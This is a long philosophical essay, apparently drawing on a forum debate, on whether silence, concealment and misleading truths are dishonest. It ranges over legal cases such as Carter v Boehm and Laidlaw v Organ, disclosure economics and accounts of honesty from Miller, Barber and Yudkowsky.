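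Silence can also be a statement. Suppose Owen tells Ruth he will read out a list of parts and asks her to stop him at anything faulty. He reads "brakes, steering, gearbox, clutch", and she doesn't stop him, although she believes the gearbox is faulty. Because they had agreed that silence would mean "no fault", she has told him that the gearbox is sound, and so she has lied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy otherwise denies that anyone can lie by omission, but it accepts that people can lie using an agreed signal. It cites People v. Meza, a 1987 California case in which Eric Luis Meza, a prospective juror, neither spoke nor raised his hand in response to questions. California law counts conduct as a statement if the person intends it as a substitute for words, so the court took his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

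Both claims can handle Meza, since he communicated an answer. The harder cases are those in which nobody has agreed what silence means.

### When withholding deceives

Thomas Carson defines withholding information as failing to offer information "that would help someone acquire true beliefs and/or correct false beliefs". Everybody constantly withholds information in this sense, but Carson thinks it amounts to deception only when there is "a clear expectation, promise, and/or professional obligation" that the person will provide the information. A shopkeeper who doesn't tell customers what he paid for his stock isn't deceiving them about it. But a tax adviser who knows of an exemption and doesn't mention it deceives her client, who concludes that he can't reduce his tax any further.

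Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, quote Carson's test as a test of when withholding is immoral. In their own definition, stated in a formal logic, Ruth withholds a fact from Owen if she believes it, doesn't communicate it to him, and intends that he not believe it. The intention condition excludes facts Ruth doesn't mention because they never cross her mind, and it makes the definition very close to the wide claim as applied to silence. They also prove that every lie, as they define lying, involves withholding. If Ruth tells Owen the gearbox is sound when she believes it is faulty, she also withholds the fact that it is faulty.

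They add a definition for people who withhold one fact to produce a belief about something else. Ruth might keep quiet about the timing belt because she expects that Owen, not knowing about it, will think the car is cheap to run. She is then trying to give him a false belief, which she isn't doing if she only wants to avoid a tedious conversation about belts.

Sakama and colleagues acknowledge that the logic can't represent expectations, promises or obligations. So it can't distinguish the tax adviser from a householder who won't tell a burglar where the valuables are. Both know something, keep it to themselves and intend the other person not to know it.

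Carson's test does distinguish them, but "clear expectation" is ambiguous. If it means that people predict they will get the information, then used-car sellers would no longer deceive anyone by keeping quiet about faults once they became so unreliable that nobody expected them to mention any. If it means that people are entitled to the information, we have to know what Ruth owes Owen before we can say whether she has deceived him. The prediction probably matters for whether she deceives him, because a client who thinks "she would have told me" treats his adviser's silence as evidence that there is nothing to tell. The entitlement matters more for whether she has wronged him.

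Jennifer Lackey holds that concealing information is deceptive. On her view, Ruth is deceptive when she removes the garage's report, even if Owen has no opinion about the gearbox before or afterwards. This suits supporters of the wide claim.

But people also conceal things without deceiving anyone, as when they draw the curtains or seal an envelope. The postman can't read the letter, but he knows that there is a letter and that somebody doesn't want him to read it. Owen doesn't know that there was ever a report. The same distinction applies to silence. If Ruth says "I'd rather not discuss the gearbox," she is withholding information openly, and Owen can pay a mechanic to look at it or go elsewhere. The insurance buyer couldn't have openly declined to discuss his plans, because the company would have wanted to know why. He needed the company not to notice that he was keeping anything back.

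Hiding the fact that one is hiding something isn't always dishonest. Someone who hides a birthday present under the coats, for example, has to conceal that she is hiding it to keep it a surprise. But a person who withholds information openly is hardly ever dishonest, even if her reasons are bad.

### Whether people own what they know

In his essay *Concealment and Exposure* (1998), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that civilised life depends on people not saying most of what they think. He imagines two writers meeting at a party soon after one has published a bad review of the other's book. They talk about property prices or their travels, and neither mentions the review, because they would then have to argue about it on the spot. Nagel thinks this kind of reticence isn't dishonest, because everybody knows the conventions.

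The wide claim doesn't imply that the two writers are dishonest either, since each knows about the review and knows that the other does. But Nagel's argument also covers cases in which one person doesn't know what the other is holding back. If you don't tell an acquaintance everything you feel about him, he may think you like him more than you do. But he doesn't expect you to tell him, and would be appalled if you did. This is a kind of acceptance, and it fits the exception for people who have accepted being misled.

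A participant in the forum discussion went further and claimed a right to withhold information. He compared it to property, saying that people shouldn't have to share every relevant fact with him, just as they shouldn't have to give him their belongings on demand. He was answering someone who saw honesty as a *commons problem*, in which each person gains by drawing on something that everyone needs and nobody has to maintain. The other person argued that if people in general ought to withhold less, someone who relies on others' openness while staying silent himself is exploiting them, and is a hypocrite if he calls this his right. The first participant replied that individual rights are one of the best ways to solve commons problems. He thought rules that demand complete openness only lead people to pretend to follow them.

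They may have been thinking of different facts, as one of them suspected. Offices would probably be more pleasant if nobody told colleagues what they thought of them, but if no seller mentioned a faulty gearbox, the car market would be worse for everyone. The economist George Akerlof showed how in 1970. Suppose good cars are worth £3,000 and bad ones £1,000, half of the cars are good, and buyers can't tell which. A buyer will pay at most £2,000, the average value. People with good cars who want at least £2,500 won't sell, so only bad cars remain, and once buyers realise this they will pay only £1,000. Every seller who hides a fault makes it harder for honest owners of good cars to get a fair price.

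The comparison with property doesn't help Ruth much anyway. You may usually keep what you own, but you may not use it however you like, and that applies to Ruth's thick oil as well as to her information. The money she makes by keeping quiet also comes from Owen's mistake, which she doesn't own.

William Penn, the Quaker who founded Pennsylvania, wrote that it is wise not to seek a secret and honest not to reveal one. One forum reader took this to mean that honesty is separate from the intention to inform. Penn was probably thinking of other people's secrets, told to you in confidence. Keeping them is honest because you have given your word.

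### Every secret, or only those that win an agreement

Taken literally, the wide claim implies that almost every secret is dishonest. A seriously ill woman says nothing to her colleagues because she doesn't want them to know, so she has chosen silence to make their beliefs less accurate than they would otherwise be. She falls under the exception for acceptance, because her colleagues know that people keep such things to themselves and do so too.

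The commenter who made the wide claim gave a much narrower example, in which someone keeps quiet because the other party would refuse an agreement if told. Perhaps only that kind of silence is dishonest. This would explain why the woman may stay silent at work but not when selling half her business to someone who is relying on her to run it for another ten years.

But some dishonest silences have nothing to do with agreements. An employee who makes a mistake and says nothing while his manager blames a colleague isn't after a deal, yet he seems about as dishonest as the insurance buyer. And some people keep quiet to get a deal without being dishonest. A book collector finds a first edition worth £500 on a market stall, priced at £2. He doesn't mention what it is, because the stallholder would then refuse to sell it at that price. Some people would call this sharp practice, but few would call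 it dishonest. The stallholder knows that some customers know more about books than he does, and he chose to price his stock without looking up what it was worth.

The case is different when a job applicant hides her pregnancy from the employer because she expects he would turn her down if he knew. He hasn't agreed to her withholding this and would probably be annoyed. But in Britain, as in many countries, it is illegal to refuse her the job because she is pregnant, so her silence only prevents him from doing something he has no right to do. This is a mild version of the second exception, for people defending themselves against a wrongdoer.

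So the prospect of an agreement matters because it gives the other person something to lose, and because someone negotiating with you is more likely than a stranger in the street to be relying on you. It isn't what makes silence dishonest. One forum participant similarly said of the insurance buyer that we don't have to tell passers-by what we know, but we owe more to people we do business with.

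### What people can infer from silence

Someone might defend silence by saying that it doesn't make anyone's beliefs less accurate, because a sensible person would work out what it means. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that in some cases such a person should be able to work it out completely. A simple game illustrates the argument. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. She can show it to a receiver or say nothing, but she can't show a false number. The receiver then guesses the number. He earns more the closer his guess is, and the sender earns more the higher it is.

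1. If senders never showed their numbers, the best guess after silence would be the average, which is 3.
2. A sender with a 4 or a 5 can do better than that by showing it.
3. Silence then means that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so the best guess falls to 2, and a sender with a 3 does better by showing it.
4. Silence then means 1 or 2, the best guess is 1.5, and a sender with a 2 does better by showing it.
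5. Only senders with a 1 are left, so silence gives them away.

If the numbers stand for the quality of cars, buyers should assume that a silent seller has the worst car on the market. Keeping quiet about a fault would then be pointless, and honest owners of good cars could escape Akerlof's problem by proving that their cars were good. But the argument depends on strong assumptions. Sellers must know how good their cars are and be able to prove it at no cost, and buyers must know this and work through the reasoning.

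Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the argument by having people play a game of this sort in a laboratory. Senders showed high numbers and withheld low ones, as the theory predicts for the early steps, but the process stopped before the end. The main reason was that many receivers weren't suspicious enough when the sender said nothing, unless they had repeated feedback on their guesses. For example, if senders show every number from 3 upwards, the hidden numbers average 1.5, so a receiver who guesses 2 overestimates them by half a point on average, which benefits the sender.

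The researchers also asked the senders what they expected the receivers to do. The senders' predictions were accurate on average and strongly related to their decisions to withhold. Senders with low numbers seem to have kept quiet because they correctly expected the receivers to be too optimistic, which is the purpose the wide claim requires. They weren't dishonest, because everyone knew the rules allowed silence. But the receivers' mistakes weaken the excuse that Owen could have worked out what Ruth's silence meant, since people who misjudge silence in a game with five numbers and no distractions will presumably also misjudge it when buying a car.

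Insurers are better placed than Owen because claims give them constant feedback, while he buys a car every few years and may never learn what was wrong with the last one. But the argument about silence doesn't help them with the man who hid his plan, because it works only if applicants with nothing to hide can prove it. An applicant can more or less prove that he doesn't smoke, but not that he has no secret intentions, and it would be strange to volunteer that he has none. Ordinary applicants therefore say nothing about their plans, so the man's silence looked exactly like theirs.

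Where the argument does work, it threatens privacy. Suppose an employer lets staff submit a clean medical report if they wish. The healthiest do so first, then the fairly healthy, and soon everyone can guess why the rest haven't. An ill employee can keep her secret only if people with nothing to hide also stay silent. This supports Nagel's conventions in a way he might have welcomed. For the same reason, some people refuse to answer certain questions even when the answer would be harmless, so that a refusal reveals nothing.

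This is difficult to keep up under pressure. One forum commenter described how managers at his company asked the staff to list their colleagues' weaknesses. He thought openly refusing would probably get him fired, so he claimed not to have noticed any. Saying "no comment" to someone who is prying can reveal as much as a confession, which may be why *On Lies and Liars* defends lying, and not just silence, about private matters.

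The problem is worse when the secret is someone else's. In another forum example, your friend Carol owns a pastry shop, and her manager, Dave, is stealing from it. Dave is also your friend, and he tells you about the theft only after you promise to keep it secret. If Carol asks whether Dave is stealing, saying you can't talk about it reveals that he is, and saying you don't know is a lie. If friendship commits you to warning Carol, you can't keep both commitments, even by staying silent. Most people would say you should break the promise, since Dave shouldn't have used it to protect a theft. But it would be odd to call you dishonest for staying silent for an hour while you decided what to do.

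### Duties to speak

Courts have had to decide when people may profit by keeping quiet, and their decisions might show what ordinary honesty requires. In a famous American case from New Orleans, a merchant named Hector Organ learned in February 1815, before the news was public, that Britain and the United States had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812. A British blockade had kept tobacco cheap. Early that morning he agreed to buy 111 hogsheads (large barrels) of it from Peter Laidlaw & Co. The firm's representative asked whether there was any news that might raise the price, and there is no evidence that Organ answered. The news soon came out and the price rose by 30 to 50%.

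In Laidlaw v. Organ (1817), Chief Justice John Marshall held that a buyer doesn't have to volunteer outside news of this kind if both sides have equal means of learning it. But he added that neither side may say or do anything "tending to impose upon the other", and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had. If nobody had asked him for news, Organ would have been much like the book collector. But someone who is asked directly for news and carries on with the deal without answering gives the impression that there isn't any. Unlike Meza, Organ had no agreed signal that made his silence mean "no", but he could see how the seller would take it.

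The legal scholar Anthony Kronman argued in 1978 that rules like Marshall's reward people for finding things out. A geologist who spends months looking for mineral deposits will stop if she has to tell every farmer what is under his land before she buys it. A house owner learns about the termites just by living there, and doesn't need a reward. This is a sensible reason to let the geologist keep quiet and make the owner speak, but it has little to do with honesty, because the geologist may want to keep the farmer ignorant as much as the owner wants to keep the buyer ignorant.

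American securities law distinguishes between silence and half-truths. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a type that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in ships' fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the rule in its public offering documents, although a regulation called Item 303 requires companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their business. In February 2018 it announced that customers were contracting for less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

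Moab, an investor, sued under Rule 10b-5(b), which prohibits untrue statements and the omission of important facts needed to make "the statements made" not misleading. The U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that the rule covers half-truths but not *pure omissions*, in which someone says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no special significance. In an illustration by Justice Sotomayor, quoted by SCOTUSblog, a child who ate a whole cake makes a pure omission if he doesn't tell his parents, but tells a half-truth if he says he had dessert.

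This looks like support for the communication condition, since a company becomes liable for leaving something out only once it has started to inform people. But Moab had a good argument that silence can mislead. Investors know that companies must report bad trends, so they take a report that mentions none to mean that there are none. By the Court's own definition, that seems to give the silence some significance. The Court answered that reading the rule Moab's way would make the words "statements made" redundant and turn a rule about fraud into one about disclosure. It also pointed out that Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 does impose liability for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, and that the regulator can still enforce Item 303. So the decision was about who can sue under which rule. Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split and Holds Pure Omissions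 Outside Reach* notes that the Court didn't say what counts as a "statement made" or when a half-truth is misleading, the questions that someone interested in honesty would most want answered.

Rules like this also have a practical justification because, as one forum participant observed, lies are easier to catch than silences. A court can compare a written statement with the facts, but to punish silence it has to establish what someone knew and why he didn't mention it.

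### The insurance buyer

Insurance has traditionally been an exception to the rule that people may keep quiet. In 1759 George Carter, the governor of Fort Marlborough in Sumatra, arranged insurance in London against a foreign enemy capturing the fort. The French captured it the next year. The underwriter, Charles Boehm, refused to pay because Carter hadn't told him how weak the fort was or that the French might attack. In Carter v Boehm (1766), Lord Mansfield explained that usually only the customer knows the facts that determine the insurer's risk, so the insurer has to trust him. He said that good faith forbids either party "by concealing what he privately knows, to draw the other into a bargain".

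This is almost the wide claim, restricted to contracts. It also applied to insurers, such as an underwriter who insures a ship for a voyage when he privately knows that it has already arrived, which was Mansfield's example. But Mansfield allowed people to be "innocently silent" about things that both sides could judge for themselves. Carter won because an underwriter in London could judge the chances of a French attack at least as well as Carter could.

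The duty that grew out of this case became harsh on ordinary customers. They had to volunteer anything a careful insurer would want to know, and could lose their cover for leaving out something they had never thought relevant. Parliament changed this with the Consumer Insurance (Disclosure and Representations) Act 2012. Consumers no longer have to volunteer anything, and must only take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts. In practice, the insurer now has to ask. This is easier than making each customer guess, because insurers know which facts matter and can print a question once for a million customers.

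Under section 3 of the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to dishonestly fail to disclose information you have a legal duty to disclose, if you intend to make a gain or cause someone a loss. Dishonesty is a separate requirement from the duty, so someone who simply forgets can break the duty without committing the crime. The government's notes on the Act gave the example of a person who intentionally doesn't mention his heart condition when applying for life insurance. Since the 2012 Act took effect, consumers have had no duty to mention a heart condition that nobody asked about, so the example presumably no longer works for them. But if keeping quiet was dishonest before the change, it can't have become honest just because Parliament made insurers responsible for asking.

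Still, the rules affect what risks an insurer has accepted. A company that could ask about a family history of heart disease but doesn't has accepted some risk of not knowing, like the stallholder who didn't look up his prices. An applicant who doesn't mention it is probably not dishonest. People in the forum discussion defended the insurance buyer in the same way, saying that the company had drafted the contract with applicants like him in mind and had knowingly taken the risk.

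This doesn't show that the company accepted being misled by him. Shops raise their prices to cover shoplifting without agreeing to it. Unlike the shops, the company did promise to pay, and it may well have to, but that is a separate question from whether he was honest when he applied. An insurer that doesn't ask about an applicant's family history takes a chance on something neither of them controls. This man controlled the outcome, had already decided it, and let the company go on treating it as a matter of chance.

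He is therefore dishonest on the wide claim, and neither exception applies, because the company hadn't accepted this and wasn't wronging him. It is less clear whether he meets the communication condition. One could argue that anyone who asks an insurer to price a risk presents it as a real risk, so he conveyed something false and may well meet the condition. One could also argue that he only filled in a form that had no question about his plans, but this excuses him because of how somebody else designed the form. He would presumably have ticked "no" if the question had been included, so it is hard to believe that its absence made him honest.

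## What dishonesty is, beyond deception

The insurance buyer kept a company misinformed, but people also call embezzlers, cheats and hypocrites dishonest. If all these people have something in common, it may show whether someone who deceives others without offering to inform them is dishonest too. Until recently, philosophers had written little about this. In *Motivation and the Virtue of Honesty*, the philosopher Christian Miller of Wake Forest University counted only two papers on the virtue of honesty from the previous forty years.

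### Not distorting the facts

On Miller's own account, honest people do not intentionally distort the facts as they see them. He explains the phrase "as they see them" in Cardiff University's *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* (2021) with the case of Samantha, who sincerely believes that the Earth is flat. When a friend asks her what shape it is, she says it is flat. Miller thinks she may lack open-mindedness and wisdom, but not honesty. In a second version, Samantha wants to keep her beliefs secret, so she tells the friend that the Earth is round, and the friend assumes she believes it. She is dishonest in this version, even though what she says is true.

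Both forum claims match Miller's view here. The friend presumably already knew the shape of the Earth, but Samantha chose her words to mislead her friend about what Samantha herself thinks, so the wide claim applies. Samantha also meets the communication condition, because she answered a question as if she meant to inform.

Miller's account fits the case of the student who denies cheating to a dean who knows the truth better than the wide claim does. The student doesn't make anyone's beliefs less accurate, but he misrepresents the facts on purpose. But Miller's account covers fewer cases of silence. If Ruth doesn't mention that the timing belt is due for replacement, she leaves out a fact, though it is a stretch to say she distorts anything.

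On this account, a deceiver can be dishonest without ever claiming to inform anyone. Putting thick oil in a gearbox misrepresents its condition, and Miller's definition doesn't require Ruth to have told Owen anything. But a poker bluff also misrepresents something, so the account seems to need much the same exceptions as the wide claim.

### Thieves and promise-breakers

Miller thinks his definition explains many other faults. Wake Forest University's *Here's the truth honesty is getting harder* (2026) quotes him as saying that honesty also prevents stealing, cheating, hypocrisy, self-deception and promise-breaking. Writing for the John Templeton Foundation, he gives the example of a student who misrepresents how he is doing by lying to his parents about his grades. A cheat misrepresents himself as keeping to the rules, and a thief presents things as his own when he knows they aren't. In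 *Can We Be Honest*, an interview in Miller's Book Review, Miller said he included stealing "to capture ordinary thinking", since most people would say that someone who steals from a retirement fund or takes a child's toy isn't honest.

The definition fits the retirement fund well, because an embezzler has to make the accounts look right. It fits the toy less well if the child is watching. A mugger who takes a wallet at knifepoint misrepresents nothing, and his victim knows what has happened. Perhaps he is violent rather than dishonest, but promise-breaking is also a problem for the definition. If Ruth sincerely promises to keep the car for Owen until Friday and then sells it on Thursday, she hasn't distorted any facts.

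Robert Roberts avoids this difficulty by dividing honesty into truthfulness and justice, where justice means giving people what they deserve, according to a summary of one of his papers by the Oxford Pastorate, a Christian organisation. He defines truthfulness as a "circumspect concern for truth in communication". It is circumspect because an honest person also cares about other people and about justice, and so doesn't tell everyone everything. The mugger and the promise-breaker can then be dishonest by being unjust, even if they are truthful.

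If Roberts is right, the wide claim can't be a complete definition of dishonesty, because it covers only faults in truthfulness. His account is also awkward to apply to people who deceive without communicating. Ruth's thickening the oil may not be a fault "in communication", but it is unjust to Owen, who pays too much for the car, so she is dishonest either way. The man who muddied his boots before meeting his friends is harder to classify. It isn't clear that he communicated anything to them, and he seems to have been a little dishonest without being unjust.

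### Motives and results

Alan Wilson (2018), in *Honesty as a Virtue*, argues that honesty centrally involves a deep motivation to avoid deceiving people. Someone who cheerfully plants false evidence lacks this motivation, whether or not she has promised anything. So Wilson's account counts against the communication condition, at least as a view about honest people.

But a person can fall short of the virtue without doing anything dishonest. Suppose Ruth tells Owen about the gearbox only because she expects his mechanic to find the fault. Miller argues that self-interested motives like this one are incompatible with honest motivation, but that several better motives, such as caring about the other person, are compatible with it. Ruth has still told Owen the truth and hidden nothing, so it would be unfair to call what she did dishonest, even if we learn little from it about how she will behave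 when there is no mechanic. The two forum claims are about acts like this, so they don't require a theory of motives.

Matt Dougherty objects to accounts like Miller's for a different reason. In *Honesty and the Truth* (2024), he argues that honest acts aim at the truth itself, not just at what the person takes to be true, and that ideally they reach it. Samantha's sincere answer aims at the truth but misses it. Dougherty also allows that acts without the relevant intention are neither honest nor dishonest, which is sensible in the case of Ruth parking in the shade because she burns easily. If honest acts aim at the truth, it is natural to think that dishonest acts aim away from it. That view would be very close to the wide claim and would cover the oil case.

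### Dishonest speech

Alex Barber gives the account most favourable to the communication condition in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2020). He argues that philosophers have overlooked dishonest speech because they have focused so much on whether lying is worse than misleading. He thinks that communicative dishonesty need not be a lie, and that it is wrong for reasons beyond the attempt to deceive. On this account, Mary's answer about Valentino's illness can be dishonest although every word is true, and it can involve a wrong that planting a handkerchief does not.

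A supporter of the condition could say that this further wrong is what "dishonest" means. But the condition holds only if nothing except speech is dishonest, and Barber's account can't show that because it covers only dishonesty in communication.

The Honesty Project's *Philosophy of Honesty Projects* describes two projects that would lead to different answers. One treats honesty as a virtue of conversation. People talk to get true information, so conversations need "quality control", which honesty helps to provide. Thickening the oil is not a fault in a conversation, so if it is dishonest, it would have to be for some other reason. The other project treats honesty as respect for a right not to be deceived. Ruth violates that right by thickening the oil just as much as by lying. People can waive rights, which would explain why a poker player can't complain about a bluff.

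In *Honest Behavior*, Cooper, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ask for much more than either of these projects does. They think a fully honest communicator has to seek the truth, say what she believes, and help the other person understand it. One of their examples is a job applicant who describes his real skills but steers the interviewer away from anything that might count against him, and uses a confident tone to hide his lack of experience. Another is a chief executive who reports the company's true earnings so cheerfully that shareholders misjudge its finances. Neither says anything false, but Cooper and colleagues don't consider either of them honest.

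They don't think honesty requires complete openness. They think a negotiator who says he would rather not reveal his lowest price is not being dishonest, though he would be if he lied about it. This fits the earlier point that people who openly withhold information are hardly ever dishonest.

Other parts of their account are less convincing. They say that people who are negligent in finding things out are dishonest, because listeners assume that a speaker has done this responsibly. But the judges in Derry v Peek had good reason to distinguish a careless director from a fraudulent one. They also say that someone who means to be honest but often leaves people confused is less honest than someone who makes himself understood. That seems to confuse honesty with skill. A new teacher whose explanations baffle the class may be just as honest as an experienced one. If he knows that he baffles them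 and doesn't care, he may be less honest, but because of his indifference rather than their confusion.

Donald Wilson, in *Norms of Truthfulness and Non-Deception in Kantian Ethics*, also thinks that carelessness matters, but he more plausibly treats it as a breach of a duty. He starts from Kant's view that people who deceive themselves can't govern their own lives properly. Deceiving others interferes with their attempts to govern theirs, so we should avoid misleading them "by word or by deed". If a stranger asks you the way to a job interview, you might misdirect him because you want the job yourself, or because you can't be bothered to think. Wilson holds that both are wrong on the same general grounds, though the first is worse. He adds that we should often volunteer information people need, but that we needn't help them harm themselves or others, and that our own need for privacy also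 limits what we should volunteer.

"By deed" covers Ruth's oil, whether or not she offered to inform anyone. But few people would call the careless stranger dishonest. So even if Wilson is right about our duties, we still need to distinguish dishonest breaches from merely inconsiderate ones. The obvious difference is that only one of the two misdirections was intended to mislead the job-hunter.

### What ordinary people count as dishonest

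Most research on honesty is about lying, so it isn't much help with conduct like this. Cooper and colleagues reviewed 169 empirical articles from fifteen journals, mainly in management, psychology and business ethics. They classified 123 (73%) as studies of whether people reported things truthfully. Only 26 concerned withholding information, and 21 concerned how people presented it. *Unconditional Honesty* (2023) makes a similar criticism, and adds that most experiments study people who lie or cheat for their own gain, which makes it hard to separate reactions to dishonesty from reactions to selfishness.

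That paper also gives a reason not to take people's general statements at face value. In public, people tend to take absolute positions, such as "lying is never ethical", and to reward others who do the same. Their private views are more complicated, and most lie fairly often. Judgements about particular cases are probably better evidence.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the speaker's aim matters. In *Lying by explaining*, Gaszczyk and Krogulska (2024) ran three experiments about people who give explanations they know to be false. Participants distinguished between cases that differed only in whether the person intended to deceive. This suggests that most people would judge the teacher who says that planets move in circles differently from Ruth. The experiments were about lying, though, and people may use "dishonest" differently.

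Judgements also depend on which side of the conversation a person is on. *The Surprising Costs of Silence* reports seven experiments with 3,883 participants about lies meant to help the hearer. People who imagined themselves as the speaker often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a kind lie. People who imagined themselves as the hearer often thought the opposite. So hearers may care little that a speaker said nothing false, even if the speaker takes comfort in it. But since the deceptions were kind, the study doesn't show how people would feel about the insurance buyer.

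Some people also treat honesty as sincerity, so that a politician is honest if he says what he really thinks, however wrong he is, as Samantha is when she says that the Earth is flat. Others treat it as accuracy, which requires him to get the facts right. In the experiments reported in *Tolerance for democratic norm violations increases when sincerity replaces accuracy* (2026), participants read about a politician called Mr Smith and rated how honest he was. They rated him as less honest if he was lying. Whether he was lying explained between 6% and 8% of the variation in the ratings in the first three experiments, excluding variation due to the other things the researchers changed. The effect was clear but not huge, so people were evidently judging his honesty by other things as well.

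All these studies concern people who say something or keep quiet when they could have spoken. They give some support to the wide claim over the view that only lies are dishonest. But they don't test the oil or muddy boots cases, which would decide between the wide claim and the communication condition.

### Being honest about when you would lie

Some people want a rule to live by more than a definition of honesty. The simplest is never to say anything you believe is false if people will go on thinking you believe it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the wizard's code, after a passage in Ursula K. Le Guin's *A Wizard of Earthsea*. In *Meta-Honesty*, he says he has long held himself to it but has never urged it on anyone else. One reason is that it favours quick-witted people. If you are miserable and somebody asks how you are, you have to think of something like "Getting along" before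 the silence becomes awkward. The other problem is that even very honest people would lie to the Gestapo about who was in the attic.

Yudkowsky proposes a different rule, which he calls *meta-honesty*. You should be at least as honest as an unusually honest person, and if someone asks you under this code when you would lie, you should answer frankly. The questions have to be hypothetical, and the person asking shouldn't use them to find out what you have done.

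In his example, a friend asks what he was doing last night, and he says he was at home. If she knows when he makes exceptions to honesty, she can be sure he wasn't at the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that. She can also rule out a secret date, because he would have said he couldn't tell her. But she can't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive from the police. She is like the buyer who knew how often a seller praised bad cars and could allow for it.

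Yudkowsky doesn't use meta-honesty to support the communication condition, although a meta-honest person does tell others how far to trust him. He says that a lie which falls under a declared exception is still deception, because even a friend who knows the code won't have every exception in mind. He therefore thinks people should ask whether they would defend the lie to someone who had never heard of meta-honesty. He also warns that the code doesn't permit people to lie just because they have admitted when they would. Likewise, Ruth couldn't become honest by publishing a list of the faults she intends to hide.

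### Other ways to deceive

In *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful*, Zack Davis replies that rules about lying don't prevent most deception. "Is this statement literally true?" can mean "Is it true as the audience will understand it?", which is often hard to know, or "Is it true on some possible interpretation?", which rules out very little. Someone who doesn't intend to inform anyone, but has promised himself not to lie, will tend to ask the second question. He will then find the nearest form of deception that the rule still allows, and may congratulate himself on his honesty.

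Davis takes an example from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged*, in which the State Science Institute wants to discredit Rearden Metal, a company's excellent new alloy. The Institute announces that after heavy use "a sudden fissure may appear", and that nobody can entirely rule out some unknown molecular reaction. Davis imagines the young scientist who drafted this. The laboratory results were superb, but his boss expects something damaging, so after writing each sentence he checks that it is literally true, and each one is.

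Promises can fail in the same way. In another example, Paris makes Opal promise not to share the content of their conversation. Opal later decides that "content" means the exact wording, and passes on a paraphrase of what Paris told her.

Real people seem to behave much like the scientist. Emma Levine, who co-wrote *Honest Behavior*, discusses people who choose one accurate figure, or quote someone out of context, to create a false impression. According to Chicago Booth, the research suggests that they usually do this on purpose, to get what they want "without feeling like liars".

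Davis is right that a rule against lying is no substitute for wanting to inform people. But his example doesn't favour the wide claim over the communication condition, because both imply that the Institute's statement is dishonest. As he says, an institution that claims to be devoted to science is asking for a very high level of trust, so the Institute has invited the public to rely on it.

He also concedes that the rule has some use. An enemy who can only select damaging truths can do less harm than one who can invent things. The rule is also easier to apply than the wide claim. You can usually tell whether you believe a sentence, but it is harder to be sure that you didn't choose it for the false impression it would give. The wide claim could therefore be the better account of dishonesty and the wizard's code still the better New Year's resolution.

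### Deep honesty

Another proposal, by three anonymous writers, sets a much higher standard. They call the habit of not saying false things *shallow honesty*, and contrast it with *deep honesty*, which means explaining what you really believe instead of managing how others will react. A shallowly honest person applies for a grant without mentioning his doubts about the project, or assures his manager that things are going well while he quietly tries to fix what isn't. A deeply honest person tells the funder about his doubts and the manager about the problems, and lets them decide what to do.

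The main argument for this is that other people know things you don't. The manager may have seen the same problem before and know a way around it. You also tend to choose badly when you choose your words for their effects, because you can only estimate how people will react to each version, and the version that looks best is often the one whose effects you have overestimated most.

Deep honesty has limits, most of which its authors set out. Nobody has to practise it all the time or tell everyone everything, and a cashier who asks how you are doesn't want the answer you would give a therapist. It doesn't excuse cruelty, and you needn't offer it to people who would use the information to do harm. It is also difficult with several audiences at once, because what most helps one may not help another. Its authors then suggest *passive* deep honesty, which means at least not trying to steer anyone.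 One reader added that a boss who is deeply honest about his attraction to a junior colleague may well be harassing her.

Deep honesty has so many limits that it can't be the minimum people must meet to avoid being dishonest, and its proponents don't say it is. Rejecting an applicant with a note that the competition was strong is shallow, but it isn't dishonest if the note is true and she knows that such notes leave things out. Some of their other examples are worse than shallow. In one, a person mentions driving a cheap car so that people will think well of him, and leaves out how much he spends on luxuries. If he wants them to conclude that he lives frugally, he is paltering, which is dishonest on the wide claim. It is probably dishonest under the communication condition too, since he is telling them about himself.

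### Whether the dispute is about a word

By the time the person who made the wide claim called the argument a word game, he thought people should ask instead whether they value others' having true beliefs for its own sake and, if so, how much they would give up for it. He added that we might value not giving others false beliefs ourselves.

Promoting true beliefs and not misleading people are different values. Suppose Ruth could stop two other sellers from fooling their customers by telling one lie to Owen. She should probably lie if what matters is how many people have true beliefs, but not if what matters is that she doesn't mislead anyone.

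The first value also leaves out most of what the forum discussion was about. Owen will be equally ignorant of the gearbox fault whether Ruth hides it or a passing mechanic hears the gearbox slip and doesn't stop to tell him. If only the accuracy of Owen's beliefs mattered, Ruth's conduct would be no worse than the mechanic's. Another participant made the related objection that a view which removes the distinction between withholding information and giving false information has probably missed something, because so many moral systems make that distinction.

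In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers recommended testing whether a dispute is verbal by banning the disputed word and seeing whether people still disagree. Suppose two people agree that Ruth thickened the oil to fool Owen, that she told him nothing false, and that he has a serious complaint against her. If one calls this dishonest and the other calls it cheating, they probably disagree only about the word. But if the second person instead thinks Owen has no complaint because nobody promised him anything, banning the word won't end the argument. Some people in the forum discussion did think the insurance buyer had done nothing wrong.

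The choice of word can also matter when people agree about everything else. We call people dishonest partly to warn others about them. Owen's uncle will check the gearbox, the mileage and Ruth's paperwork if you tell him she is dishonest, but he may not if you tell him only that she has never been known to lie. Blame changes too. In all four experiments about Mr Smith, participants were less willing to tolerate his inciting the public if he was lying, although the effect was small in three of them. English courts can convict people of theft and some kinds of fraud only if they acted dishonestly, so someone has to decide what counts as dishonest.

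If calling someone dishonest serves as a warning, we can judge a definition of the word by how well it serves that purpose. The communication condition would weaken the warning by excluding a person who thickens the oil, even though that person may well lie about the mileage later. The wide claim without exceptions would also weaken it, by grouping Ruth with everyone who has ever hidden a present.

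### Cheapening the charge

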